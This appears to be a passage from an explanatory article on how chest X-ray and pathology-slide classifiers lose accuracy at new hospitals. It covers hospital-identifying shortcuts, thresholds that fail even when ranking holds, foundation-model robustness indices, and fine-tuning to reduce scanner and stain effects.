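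However, the local model at Mount Sinai had some advantages unrelated to skill at recognising disease. Images there were labelled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, and a model trained on them could learn that convention. The hospital's inpatient wards and emergency department also used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department), so recognising the scanner helped predict the diagnosis.

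### How a difference in pneumonia rates becomes a shortcut

The same thing happened between hospitals on a much larger scale. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The looser labels probably also widened the gap.

A network can exploit this difference only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images almost three-quarters of the regions of each image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.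 Differences in scanning, processing or file compression could leave such traces. Networks that read tissue slides can also identify the source hospital.

Once a network knows the hospital, it can combine the local pneumonia rate with what it sees in the lungs. By Bayes' rule,

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

The first factor is 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at NIH. Two X-rays showing identical lungs, one from each hospital, should therefore get odds that differ by a factor of about 43. Training reduces a network's prediction errors, and using the hospital reduces them a great deal, so the network learns to use it. Adjusting the odds by hospital is correct as long as every image comes from one of these two hospitals.

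An internal test on pooled data then makes the model look better than it is. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. In 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, then, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It has to guess in the 25% of pairs where both images came from the same hospital, and it gets the remaining 2% wrong:

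AUROC = 0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested this rule, and it scored 0.861. Their joint model scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. Pooling the data raised the overall score by more than 0.12 without making the model noticeably better at either hospital.

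The adjustment has no basis at a third hospital. An Indiana image may look slightly more like Mount Sinai's or NIH's images for reasons unrelated to disease, and the network will raise or lower its score to match. If it shifts every Indiana image's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same and only the probabilities are wrong. If it shifts some scores more than others because the hospitals have several kinds of scanner, the ranking also gets worse.

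To isolate the effect of pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
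| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored better on internal tests when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. This clearly inflated the internal score. It is less certain that it hurt performance in Indiana, because those figures again depend on 39 cases and their margins of error overlap. In the main experiment, the joint model had the highest AUROC of the three models in Indiana, so its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was due more to an inflated internal score than to poor results at the new hospital.

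External validation does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to find collapsed lungs may learn to find tubes instead. This shortcut would work at any hospital that treats the condition the same way, so the model would pass an external test there. But it would miss untreated patients, the ones an emergency department needs to find.

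### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 researchers built thousands of machine-learning systems to detect COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). COVID-19 images were scarce, so many developers took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington audited this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (described by the university's Allen School, 2021).

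They call the problem worst-case confounding. The disease rate is 100% in one collection and 0% in the other, so a network that recognises which collection an X-ray came from gets an AUROC of 1 without learning anything about COVID-19. Janizek explains that methods that correct for weaker associations fail here because the source and the diagnosis match perfectly.

The team recreated the published approach and trained hundreds of slightly different models. These did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The team expected a smaller drop with a second training set, whose images all came from a single region, but models trained on it lost a similar amount of accuracy.

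The researchers then looked for the features the models were using. Maps of the most influential parts of each image often highlighted text, arrows and corners as well as lungs. When the researchers swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the models' outputs changed. Physics World reports that changing the data made a large difference but changing the network's design made little. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative cases.

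In separate work on COVID-19, Haynes found that networks first trained on other chest X-rays lost much less performance on new data than networks first trained on everyday photographs, and relied less on areas outside the lungs.

These detectors probably affected few patients. DeGrave judged their clinical use to be "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed at least one of the flawed models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

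### Recent tests that disagree about ranking

Later studies of research models differ widely on how well the models' rankings transfer. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections: ChestX-ray14 from NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. They tested every model on all four. AUROCs, averaged over six categories, ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 when models were tested on the collection they were trained on, and from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.90 when they were tested on the others.

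The losses depended heavily on which hospitals were used for training and testing. Models trained in Spain lost 0.11 to 0.14 at NIH but 0.30 to 0.39 at Stanford. One NIH model lost only 0.02 in Spain, and one Stanford model did 0.06 better in Spain than at Stanford. Another network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right 98.5% of the time, so the data that researchers use most still contain the traces that Zech and colleagues found.

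Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found much smaller losses. They trained a convolutional network, which analyzes an image by combining small local patterns, and a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another, on the NIH collection. At Stanford, the convolutional network's AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 and the transformer's from 0.844 to 0.803. At two hospitals in Hanoi, both networks did better than on the NIH images. The convolutional network's AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings that could be compared.

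Both studies therefore trained models on NIH images and tested them on Stanford images, with almost opposite results.

| NIH to Stanford | Rafferty and Rajan | Chapagai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | About 25,000 | 76,491 |
| Categories averaged | 6, including "no finding" | 8 findings |
| Source of the Stanford labels | Software reading radiologists' reports | Agreement of three or five radiologists |
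| AUROC at NIH | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| AUROC at Stanford | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.80 to 0.82 |

Poor label quality is a likely cause of these losses. Software that extracts diagnoses from written reports can misread a phrase such as "no evidence of pneumonia" as a positive finding. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 Stanford images, and each agreed with only about half of the labels. For pneumonia, one agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%. When a radiologist disagreed with a label, the original report usually matched the radiologist's reading.

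But poor labels cannot explain the whole difference. Models trained at Stanford scored 0.74 to 0.85 against the same faulty labels, so the labels were far from random. The Boston collection was labelled with the same software, but models trained on it scored only 0.50 to 0.58 at Stanford, so the Stanford models had not simply learned the software's labelling patterns.

The remaining differences between the studies are in the images and the training. Rafferty and Rajan used only the standard view, in which patients face away from the X-ray source, and discarded many images from the more common categories to balance the numbers. Chapagai and colleagues kept all frontal views and had about three times as many training images. They also varied the brightness, contrast and position of the images during training, which makes a network less likely to depend on one hospital's image processing. Neither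 study tested these differences separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

The very low scores also seem to be partly due to unstable training. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network's design. Yet among their Boston models tested in Spain, one design scored 0.860 and a closely related one scored 0.485. They trained each design once per dataset, so a second run might have given a different result.

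Other studies found results closer to the smaller losses. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2026) took a model trained on the Boston collection and tested it on X-rays from the US Veterans Health Administration. It found little loss on 13 of 14 labels. Among the patient and examination groups compared, performance varied most with the year of the X-ray. *CheXpedition* (2020) found that existing models did at least as well as the average radiologist on images from an outside institution. A model can rank X-rays little better than guessing after a move between hospitals, but this isn't the normal result.

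Differences in labels and images could explain the rise in Hanoi, so it does not show that the NIH networks worked better on Vietnamese patients. Five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas software produced the NIH labels, so some apparent errors at NIH were probably correct findings that the labels had missed. The Hanoi images were also all standard views of adults. Stanford's labels were better than NIH's too, so the small fall there may understate how much performance the networks lost because of the change of hospital.

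### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

Thresholds often failed at new hospitals even where the models still ranked images well. Chapagai and colleagues chose a threshold for each finding on NIH data and used it unchanged at the new hospitals. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, although its AUROC there was still 0.83. It flagged one of the 121 images with edema, and the transformer flagged none. For an enlarged heart, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

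Edema was more common at Stanford (17% of images against 2%), but that cannot account for the fall, because sensitivity counts only the patients who have the condition. Those patients must have received lower scores relative to the threshold. If S₁ is the score of a random patient with edema, S₀ the score of a random patient without it, t the threshold and δ the amount by which every score falls at the new hospital, then

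P(S₁ − δ > S₀ − δ) = P(S₁ > S₀)

P(S₁ − δ > t) < P(S₁ > t)

The first line is the AUROC, which stays the same because δ cancels out. The second is the sensitivity, which falls because the scores shift but the threshold does not.

A simple model shows how large the shift would have to be. Suppose the scores of patients with and without edema follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 1.35 apart. This gives an AUROC of 0.83. A threshold 0.19 above the centre of the edema curve catches 42% of cases. If every score falls by 2.2, perhaps because the new hospital processes its images differently, the AUROC is still 0.83 but the same threshold catches only 0.8% of cases. The real scores probably did not all move by the same amount, but a mostly uniform shift of this size would produce the Stanford result.

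The choice of threshold made the networks miss more cases. Chapagai and colleagues picked the value that maximised the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and PPV that is low if either is low. For a rare finding, this tends to give a strict threshold, because a looser one produces many false alarms. The networks therefore missed more than half of edema cases even at NIH, and a fall in scores left almost no edema cases above the threshold.

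At Stanford, however, the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.495 to 0.700. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, most models flagged far too many images at new hospitals. One NIH model still ranked images well in Spain (AUROC 0.882, against 0.914 at the NIH), but its specificity fell from 0.755 to 0.175. A hospital could not predict from the AUROC alone whether the model would miss nearly all patients with the disease or flag nearly everyone.

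The usual remedy is to choose a new threshold using labelled images from the new hospital, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. They also tested whether a hospital could spot individual errors without labels by looking at heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the score. DeGrave and Janizek had used such maps on many images to discover shortcuts. The maps were of little use for judging a single diagnosis, because those for wrong flags usually looked as plausible as those for correct ones. The networks' confidence was a better guide. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

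### Ten published models with a new threshold at every hospital

A hospital can restore the sensitivity it wants by choosing a new threshold, but this doesn't improve how the model ranks patients, and it leads to more false alarms. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, measured this effect on 466,135 X-rays in 12 collections from six countries. Seven were established public collections, and five came from hospitals in China, Japan and Germany whose images had not been used to train any of the models. For each finding in each collection, the researchers set the threshold that caught 95% of cases and measured how many patients without the finding the model could clear. They set each threshold using the test images themselves, so the results correspond to perfect local tuning.

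The two best models, MAVL and MedKLIP, had an average specificity of 0.37. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had a given finding, such a model would detect 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 567 of the other 900. Across the actual collections, about four in five flagged images were false alarms. Average specificity across the models was 0.15 for small findings such as nodules and 0.34 for findings spread over the lungs.

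MAVL and MedKLIP are foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Both learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and also use written medical knowledge about what each disease looks like. They did somewhat better than DenseNet and ResNet, two older convolutional networks that ranked next. Three other foundation models that learned from images and text, CheXzero, BioViL-T and PsPG, did worse than the older networks.

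Most models did worse on the hospital collections than on the public ones. Specificity was lower by 0.13 for MAVL, 0.15 for DenseNet and 0.09 for MedKLIP, which was the best model on the hospital data at about 0.33. Part of this gap arose because DenseNet and ResNet had trained on several of the public collections, including PadChest, so their public scores partly reflected performance on familiar sources. ResNet beat MAVL in Spain, with a specificity of 0.48 against 0.40, but that result is from PadChest and is therefore weak evidence about transfer. The two groups of collections also differed in their labels and in which findings they covered, so the gap does not measure only the effect of moving to new hospitals.

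Xu and colleagues tested the models as published and describe them as research models, unlike the commercial products in earlier comparisons. Their results are a reason for caution about using such models alone to rule out disease. A radiologist who reads every image anyway could accept a different threshold, and false alarms would have different consequences.

### Children in three countries

Children's chests differ from adults' in size and shape, and collections of their X-rays are smaller. In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) used 5,824 X-rays from Guangzhou, China, to train and internally test a research model that detects pneumonia. Nazim-E-Alam then tested it on 3,257 images from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam, without changing the model or its threshold.

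| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |

Both the ranking and the threshold failed here, though to very different degrees. *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary by the medical-imaging software company PYCAD, gives the threshold as 0.9999728 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was almost completely certain about nearly every pneumonia case in Guangzhou, so even a slight loss of certainty elsewhere could put a case below the threshold. A lower threshold, also chosen on Guangzhou data, raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only 15.9% in Vietnam, so the extreme threshold made the problem worse but was not its only cause.

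Nazim-E-Alam then used 163 labelled images from Bangladesh to recalibrate the model by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a new probability. The curve always rises, so the order of patients and the AUROC stay the same. On images kept aside for testing, sensitivity recovered to 88.3%, but specificity was 47.9% and the model flagged 78.5% of all children.

These figures imply that about 73% of the children in the Bangladeshi test images had pneumonia, so roughly four in five alerts there were correct. In a clinic where 10% of the children had it, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would still flag more than half of all the children, and only about one alert in six would be correct. When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the recalibration 200 times with different sets of 163 images, sensitivity recovered reliably but specificity varied widely. A hospital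 can learn from a small local sample that its threshold is wrong, but may not learn precisely where to set the new one.

The high score in Guangzhou may depend partly on shortcuts. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied the widely used Kermany collection of children's X-rays, which also comes from Guangzhou and is probably the source of Nazim-E-Alam's training images. They built a classifier that used only properties of the image files, not the pictures themselves. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992 within the training images but 0.496, about the same as guessing, on the collection's official test images.

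Some of the model's remaining ability to rank patients abroad may also come from shortcuts. PYCAD reports that the model's AUROC for pneumonia on the Bangladeshi images was 0.719 when it saw only the background and 0.667 when it saw only the borders. The X-rays of children with pneumonia in that collection evidently differed from the others outside the lungs too. Different definitions of pneumonia could also have lowered the Vietnamese score. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which compares adult and child data from Vietnam, had to merge three diagnoses in the children's collection to match a single pneumonia label for adults.

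Age can matter within adult collections too. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks, tested on the collections it had trained on, had an AUROC of 0.88 at Stanford for patients aged 40 to 64 but 0.60 for those under 40. In Spain the figures were 0.97 and 0.68. At NIH the AUROC for patients under 40 was much higher, at 0.85, and the lowest was 0.61, for patients over 65, who supplied only 12% of the images. The network usually did worst on groups with few training images, and an average over each collection would have hidden this.

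### Products in clinical use

Nearly all of the results above come from research models, and companies may train and tune their products more carefully. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes version 5 of Inspectra CXR, a Thai system intended as a second reader for radiologists. Its average AUROC was 0.994 on data like its training data and 0.970 across 13 hospitals, a fall of 0.024. The developers ran the study, and all the hospitals were in Thailand, where the model was built. It is still a good example of a classifier that continued to rank images well across many sites, though an average AUROC does not show whether one threshold would have worked at all 13.

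Tuberculosis is the clearest case of established clinical use. The World Health Organization has endorsed software that reads chest X-rays to decide who should have further tests for the disease. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, compared seven such products on adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. Xu and colleagues reviewed ten head-to-head comparisons of X-ray software and found that results depended on the threshold and that the number of false alarms varied between products.

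Such software may be unsafe for children even if it is endorsed for adults. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that models developed on adults do worse in children, particularly those under two. One adult-trained system had a sensitivity as low as 19% when researchers used it to decide which children needed further tests for tuberculosis.

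## Tumour detection on tissue slides from other laboratories

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The laboratory preserves and slices the tissue, then dyes it because unstained tissue is nearly transparent. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide. The image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches.

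Laboratories differ at each of these steps. They use different dye mixtures, leave the tissue in them for different lengths of time and cut slices of different thickness, so the same kind of tissue can look deep purple at one hospital and pale pink at another. Scanners add differences in colour and sharpness. Of five Dutch hospitals that supplied slides for the widely used Camelyon collections, three had the same scanner model and the other two each had a different one, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026). Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals. A network can use such differences to work out where an image came from, as it can with the metal markers on chest X-rays.

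### Five hospitals in Camelyon17

The WILDS benchmark includes a tumour-detection task built from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from patients with breast cancer. Pathologists check these nodes to see whether the cancer has spread. The task uses 50 slides, ten from each of five hospitals, cut into 455,954 patches. According to *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025), a patch counts as tumour if its central square, 32 pixels wide, contains at least one tumour pixel. A patch counts as normal if it has no tumour and normal tissue fills at least a fifth of its central square. Half the patches show tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

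Models train on three of the hospitals. WILDS reserves a fourth, the validation hospital, for choosing which saved version of a model to keep, and a fifth for the final test. According to *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021), the WILDS team picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. So the task is probably harder than moving a model between hospitals typically is.

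Koh and colleagues found that a standard network classified 93.2% of patches correctly on held-out data from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on data from the test hospital. Guessing would give 50%, so the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The 70.3% is an average over training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The standard deviation between runs was 6.4 percentage points, so two networks built the same way could easily differ by ten points at the new hospital.

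*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows an even wider spread across many types of network. Among models that were 95% accurate at the known hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The spread remained after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model. Pretraining the networks on everyday photographs did not make the results more predictable. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

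Some models reached 95% at the test hospital, so its patches cannot be much harder to classify than the others. Most of the average loss must therefore come from what the networks had learned. A network can separate tumour from normal tissue by the shape and crowding of the nuclei, or partly by shades of colour that distinguish them only in the training hospitals' stains. Either approach may score 95% on internal validation, so a developer cannot tell from that score which one a network uses.

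Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, repeated the experiment with the WILDS training recipe. Their network was 96.6% accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at the validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. Compared with the training hospitals, its error rate was about six times as high at the validation hospital and nearly ten times as high at the test hospital. They used only images from the training hospitals to choose which version of the network to keep, which is closer to what a developer could do before a sale. This may explain why their test result is slightly below the original 70.3%, but the difference is also well within the normal spread between runs.

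Most of the network's errors were missed tumours. Half the patches at the two new hospitals showed tumour, but the network's average predicted probability of tumour was 34%. If nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, these figures would mean that it missed about 45% of the tumour patches and wrongly flagged about 13% of the normal ones.

The network's predictions still helped Vadlamani and colleagues estimate how common tumour patches were at the new hospitals from 100 labelled examples. Adding the predictions to those labels reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by 16%. The reduction was 28% when they also used the labels to correct the network for differences between slides and hospitals.

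### Foundation models and the Robustness Index

The networks in these experiments were trained on data from three hospitals. Pathology foundation models are trained on far more slides, 3.1 million in one case, and mostly without labels. They turn each patch into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Patches that share features the model has learned to detect get similar embeddings. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings for each task. One might expect a model trained on so many slides to ignore differences in staining.

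de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this on ten models. They took 2,000 patches from patients with five types of cancer at five medical centres and found the 50 patches whose embeddings were closest to each one. Their Robustness Index compares how many of these neighbours share the patch's biology with how many share its hospital:

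R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all patches, j runs over the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, y is the cancer type and c is the hospital. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a breast-cancer patch from hospital A has only ten neighbours. Five are breast cancer from A, one is breast cancer from elsewhere, three are other cancers from A, and one is another cancer from elsewhere. Six neighbours share the patch's cancer type and eight share its hospital, so the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If a better model replaced two of the other cancers from A with breast cancers from elsewhere, the ratio would be 8/6, or 1.33. The full index adds up each count across all patches before dividing.

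An index above 1 means that biology influences which patches end up close together more than the hospital does, but not that the model is good. Two patches chosen at random from this set are as likely to share a cancer type as a hospital (21% in both cases), so a model that scattered the patches at random would score about 1.

Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten models to score above 1. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

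de Jong and colleagues also checked whether the hospital contributed to mistakes. They assigned each patch the cancer type that was most common among its nearest neighbours. When the answer was wrong, they looked at where the neighbours responsible for it came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, which had patches from all five hospitals, so one in five of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

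*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarises a larger study in which Kömen and colleagues gave 20 foundation models robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores use a later version of the index, on which 1 means full robustness, and are not comparable with the earlier ratios. Virchow2, for example, scores 0.86 on this version. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Kömen and colleagues also tried standardising the images' colours and statistically removing hospital differences from the embeddings, but even together these corrections did not eliminate the falls in performance between hospitals.

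Model rankings do not seem to depend much on which slides researchers use. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies a different measure to 20 models and finds similar rankings on three collections, with a correlation of about 0.90.

### Fine-tuning to weaken the hospital's influence

In 2026 Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv reduced the hospital's influence on ten existing models by training them a little further. Every model improved, and their average score on the later index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon slides, Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.02 to 0.70, although none of the fine-tuning data came from the five Camelyon hospitals. The score of its predecessor, Phikon, rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

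Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon patches grouped by scanner, regardless of whether a patch contained tumour. Patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed one group, and the other two hospitals each had their own. After fine-tuning, patches from different hospitals were mixed together, and the embeddings divided mainly into tumour and normal tissue.

Performance on medical tasks improved much less than the robustness index. Filiot and colleagues report an overall gain of 43%, but this figure appears to come from the models' ranks on three benchmarks. The average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 on 63 tasks that involved classifying whole slides or predicting outcomes from them. In tests of predicting gene activity from tissue images, the average correlation with measured activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. These small gains are still useful, especially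 since making the models more robust could have made them less accurate.

### When encoding the hospital causes errors

A model can encode which hospital a patch came from without making more mistakes in detecting tumours. Its embedding can hold information about both the hospital and the tissue, and a classifier can learn to use the numbers that separate tumour from normal tissue and give little weight to the rest.

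*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that Phikon-v2 had a robustness index of 0.023 on Camelyon before fine-tuning, meaning that the hospital almost completely determined which patches the model placed close together. Its balanced accuracy there was nevertheless 95.5%. Fine-tuning raised the index to 0.775 and the accuracy to 96.5%. Averaged over three collections, accuracy was 94.4% both before and after fine-tuning.

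Differences between hospitals cause errors when the hospital is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, as it was in the pooled chest X-rays. They can also cause errors when a classifier compares whole embeddings, because differences in staining then count as much as differences in tissue. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared two kinds of classifier on 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. One assigned each slide to the tumour type whose average embedding was most similar. The other learned which patches and features to give weight to, and was about 12 percentage points more accurate on average across eight foundation models.

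Models whose embeddings grouped slides more strongly by hospital tended to do worse with both classifiers, though the link was weaker for the classifier that learned its own weights. With only eight models, the evidence for either link is not strong. Virchow2 was the most accurate with both classifiers, although three other models grouped the slides less strongly by hospital.

*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) shows how badly direct comparison of embeddings can fail at judging which of two patches is more like a reference patch. When all three patches came from the same institution, pathology foundation models were right 63% to 69% of the time on one large collection. When the matching patch came from another institution and the non-matching patch came from the same institution as the reference, accuracy fell to between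 18% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models evidently often chose the patch from the same institution. General-purpose models that handle both text and images lost less accuracy. Because the test was deliberately designed so that the institution pointed to the wrong answer, it overstates the losses a trained classifier would have in ordinary use.

A model that strongly encodes where an image came from can still be the most accurate on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on grading prostate cancer, using nine slides from nine patients. HistoEncoder, which had trained only on prostate tissue, made it easiest to identify which slide a patch came from (90.3% accuracy). It also graded the most patches correctly on slides it had not trained on (59.7%). Virchow2 encoded the slide less strongly (81.0%) but graded only 47.2% of patches correctly on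 new slides.

All seven models were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on new slides than on new patches from slides used in training. The nine slides all came from one hospital, so some losses that look like the effect of a new laboratory may occur with any new patient. Nine slides are too few to rank the models with confidence.

### How much accuracy foundation models lose

How much performance is lost depends heavily on the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compares ten foundation models on data from centres and scanners that their classifiers were not trained on. Performance remained high when the task was to decide whether a whole slide contained tumour, but clearly fell when it was to sort individual patches into several tissue types. A decision about a whole slide draws on many patches, so a few errors may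 matter less, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing between several.

These losses did not appear in tests where the training and test data both included every centre. Virchow2 and UNI2-h were the most robust on the patches, while Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most. This fits the high Robustness Index of Virchow2 and the low one of Phikon-v2, so the index may help identify the most and least robust models, even though it does not measure accuracy.

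Foundation models seem to improve on older networks. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve of them with convolutional networks under eleven realistic changes to the images. The foundation models were consistently more robust to these changes, and they also did better on new sources of data. Medium-sized models did as well as or better than larger ones. Accuracy still fell, and varied more, when the researchers split the data so that the test images were unlike the training images.

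Developers can also reduce the effect of staining and scanners when they train the final classifier. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) tests this with eight foundation models and 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. The researchers penalised classifiers during training for responding to technical differences. The classifiers became less sensitive to those differences and more accurate, and the foundation models did not have to be changed.

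Choosing the classifier with the best internal score is not a reliable way to get one that copes with differences in staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* covers 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, from stained slides. Their AUROCs on the original images ranged from 0.77 to 0.91. When the researchers simulated four other staining conditions, a model's sensitivity to the changes was only weakly related to its original AUROC (correlation −0.28).

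### Two hospitals with large shifts and one large loss

A hospital usually has no labels for new slides, so it cannot calculate a model's accuracy directly, but it can check whether the images have changed. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested whether such changes indicate that a model's performance has fallen. They used PathGen-CLIP, a foundation model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. It classifies a patch by comparing the patch's embedding with those of two phrases, one describing a tumour patch and one a normal patch. The model had not been trained on Camelyon17, and the researchers did not adjust it.

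The researchers treated images from the three WILDS training hospitals as the reference, as if the model already worked well there, and compared images from the validation and test hospitals with them. They divided each difference by the difference normally found between a random batch of reference images and the full reference set. By two measures, the shift at both hospitals was about 25 times this normal variation. By a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, the shift was much larger at the test hospital than at the validation hospital.

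The table compares these results with those of the network that Vadlamani and colleagues trained. The patch counts show that both studies used the same two hospitals.

| Compared with the three WILDS training hospitals | Validation hospital (34,904 patches) | Test hospital (85,054 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of normal variation | About 130 | About 270 |
| Change in PathGen-CLIP's AUROC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
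| Change in the other network's accuracy | −17.9 points | −29.3 points |

An alarm based on the images alone would have gone off at both hospitals. For PathGen-CLIP, it would have been correct at the validation hospital but false at the test hospital, where the shift was larger by the third measure. The network trained on the three reference hospitals lost more accuracy at the test hospital than at the validation hospital. A large shift is therefore a reason to check a model, but its size does not show how much performance has been lost, because the same change in staining or scanning can harm one model and leave another unaffected.

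Guan and Zhou suggest also monitoring the model's confidence, which requires no labels. If p is the predicted probability of tumour, one of their measures is

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

A patch with a probability of 0.80 contributes 0.60 to the average confidence, while one with a probability of 0.47 contributes 0.06. Average confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the validation hospital, where the AUROC also fell, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the test hospital, where the AUROC rose slightly.

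The measure was therefore right at both hospitals, in all 20 batches of images that the researchers drew from each. But batches from one hospital share the same stains and scanner, so the evidence amounts to two cases. Checking confidence would also miss a model that was confidently wrong.

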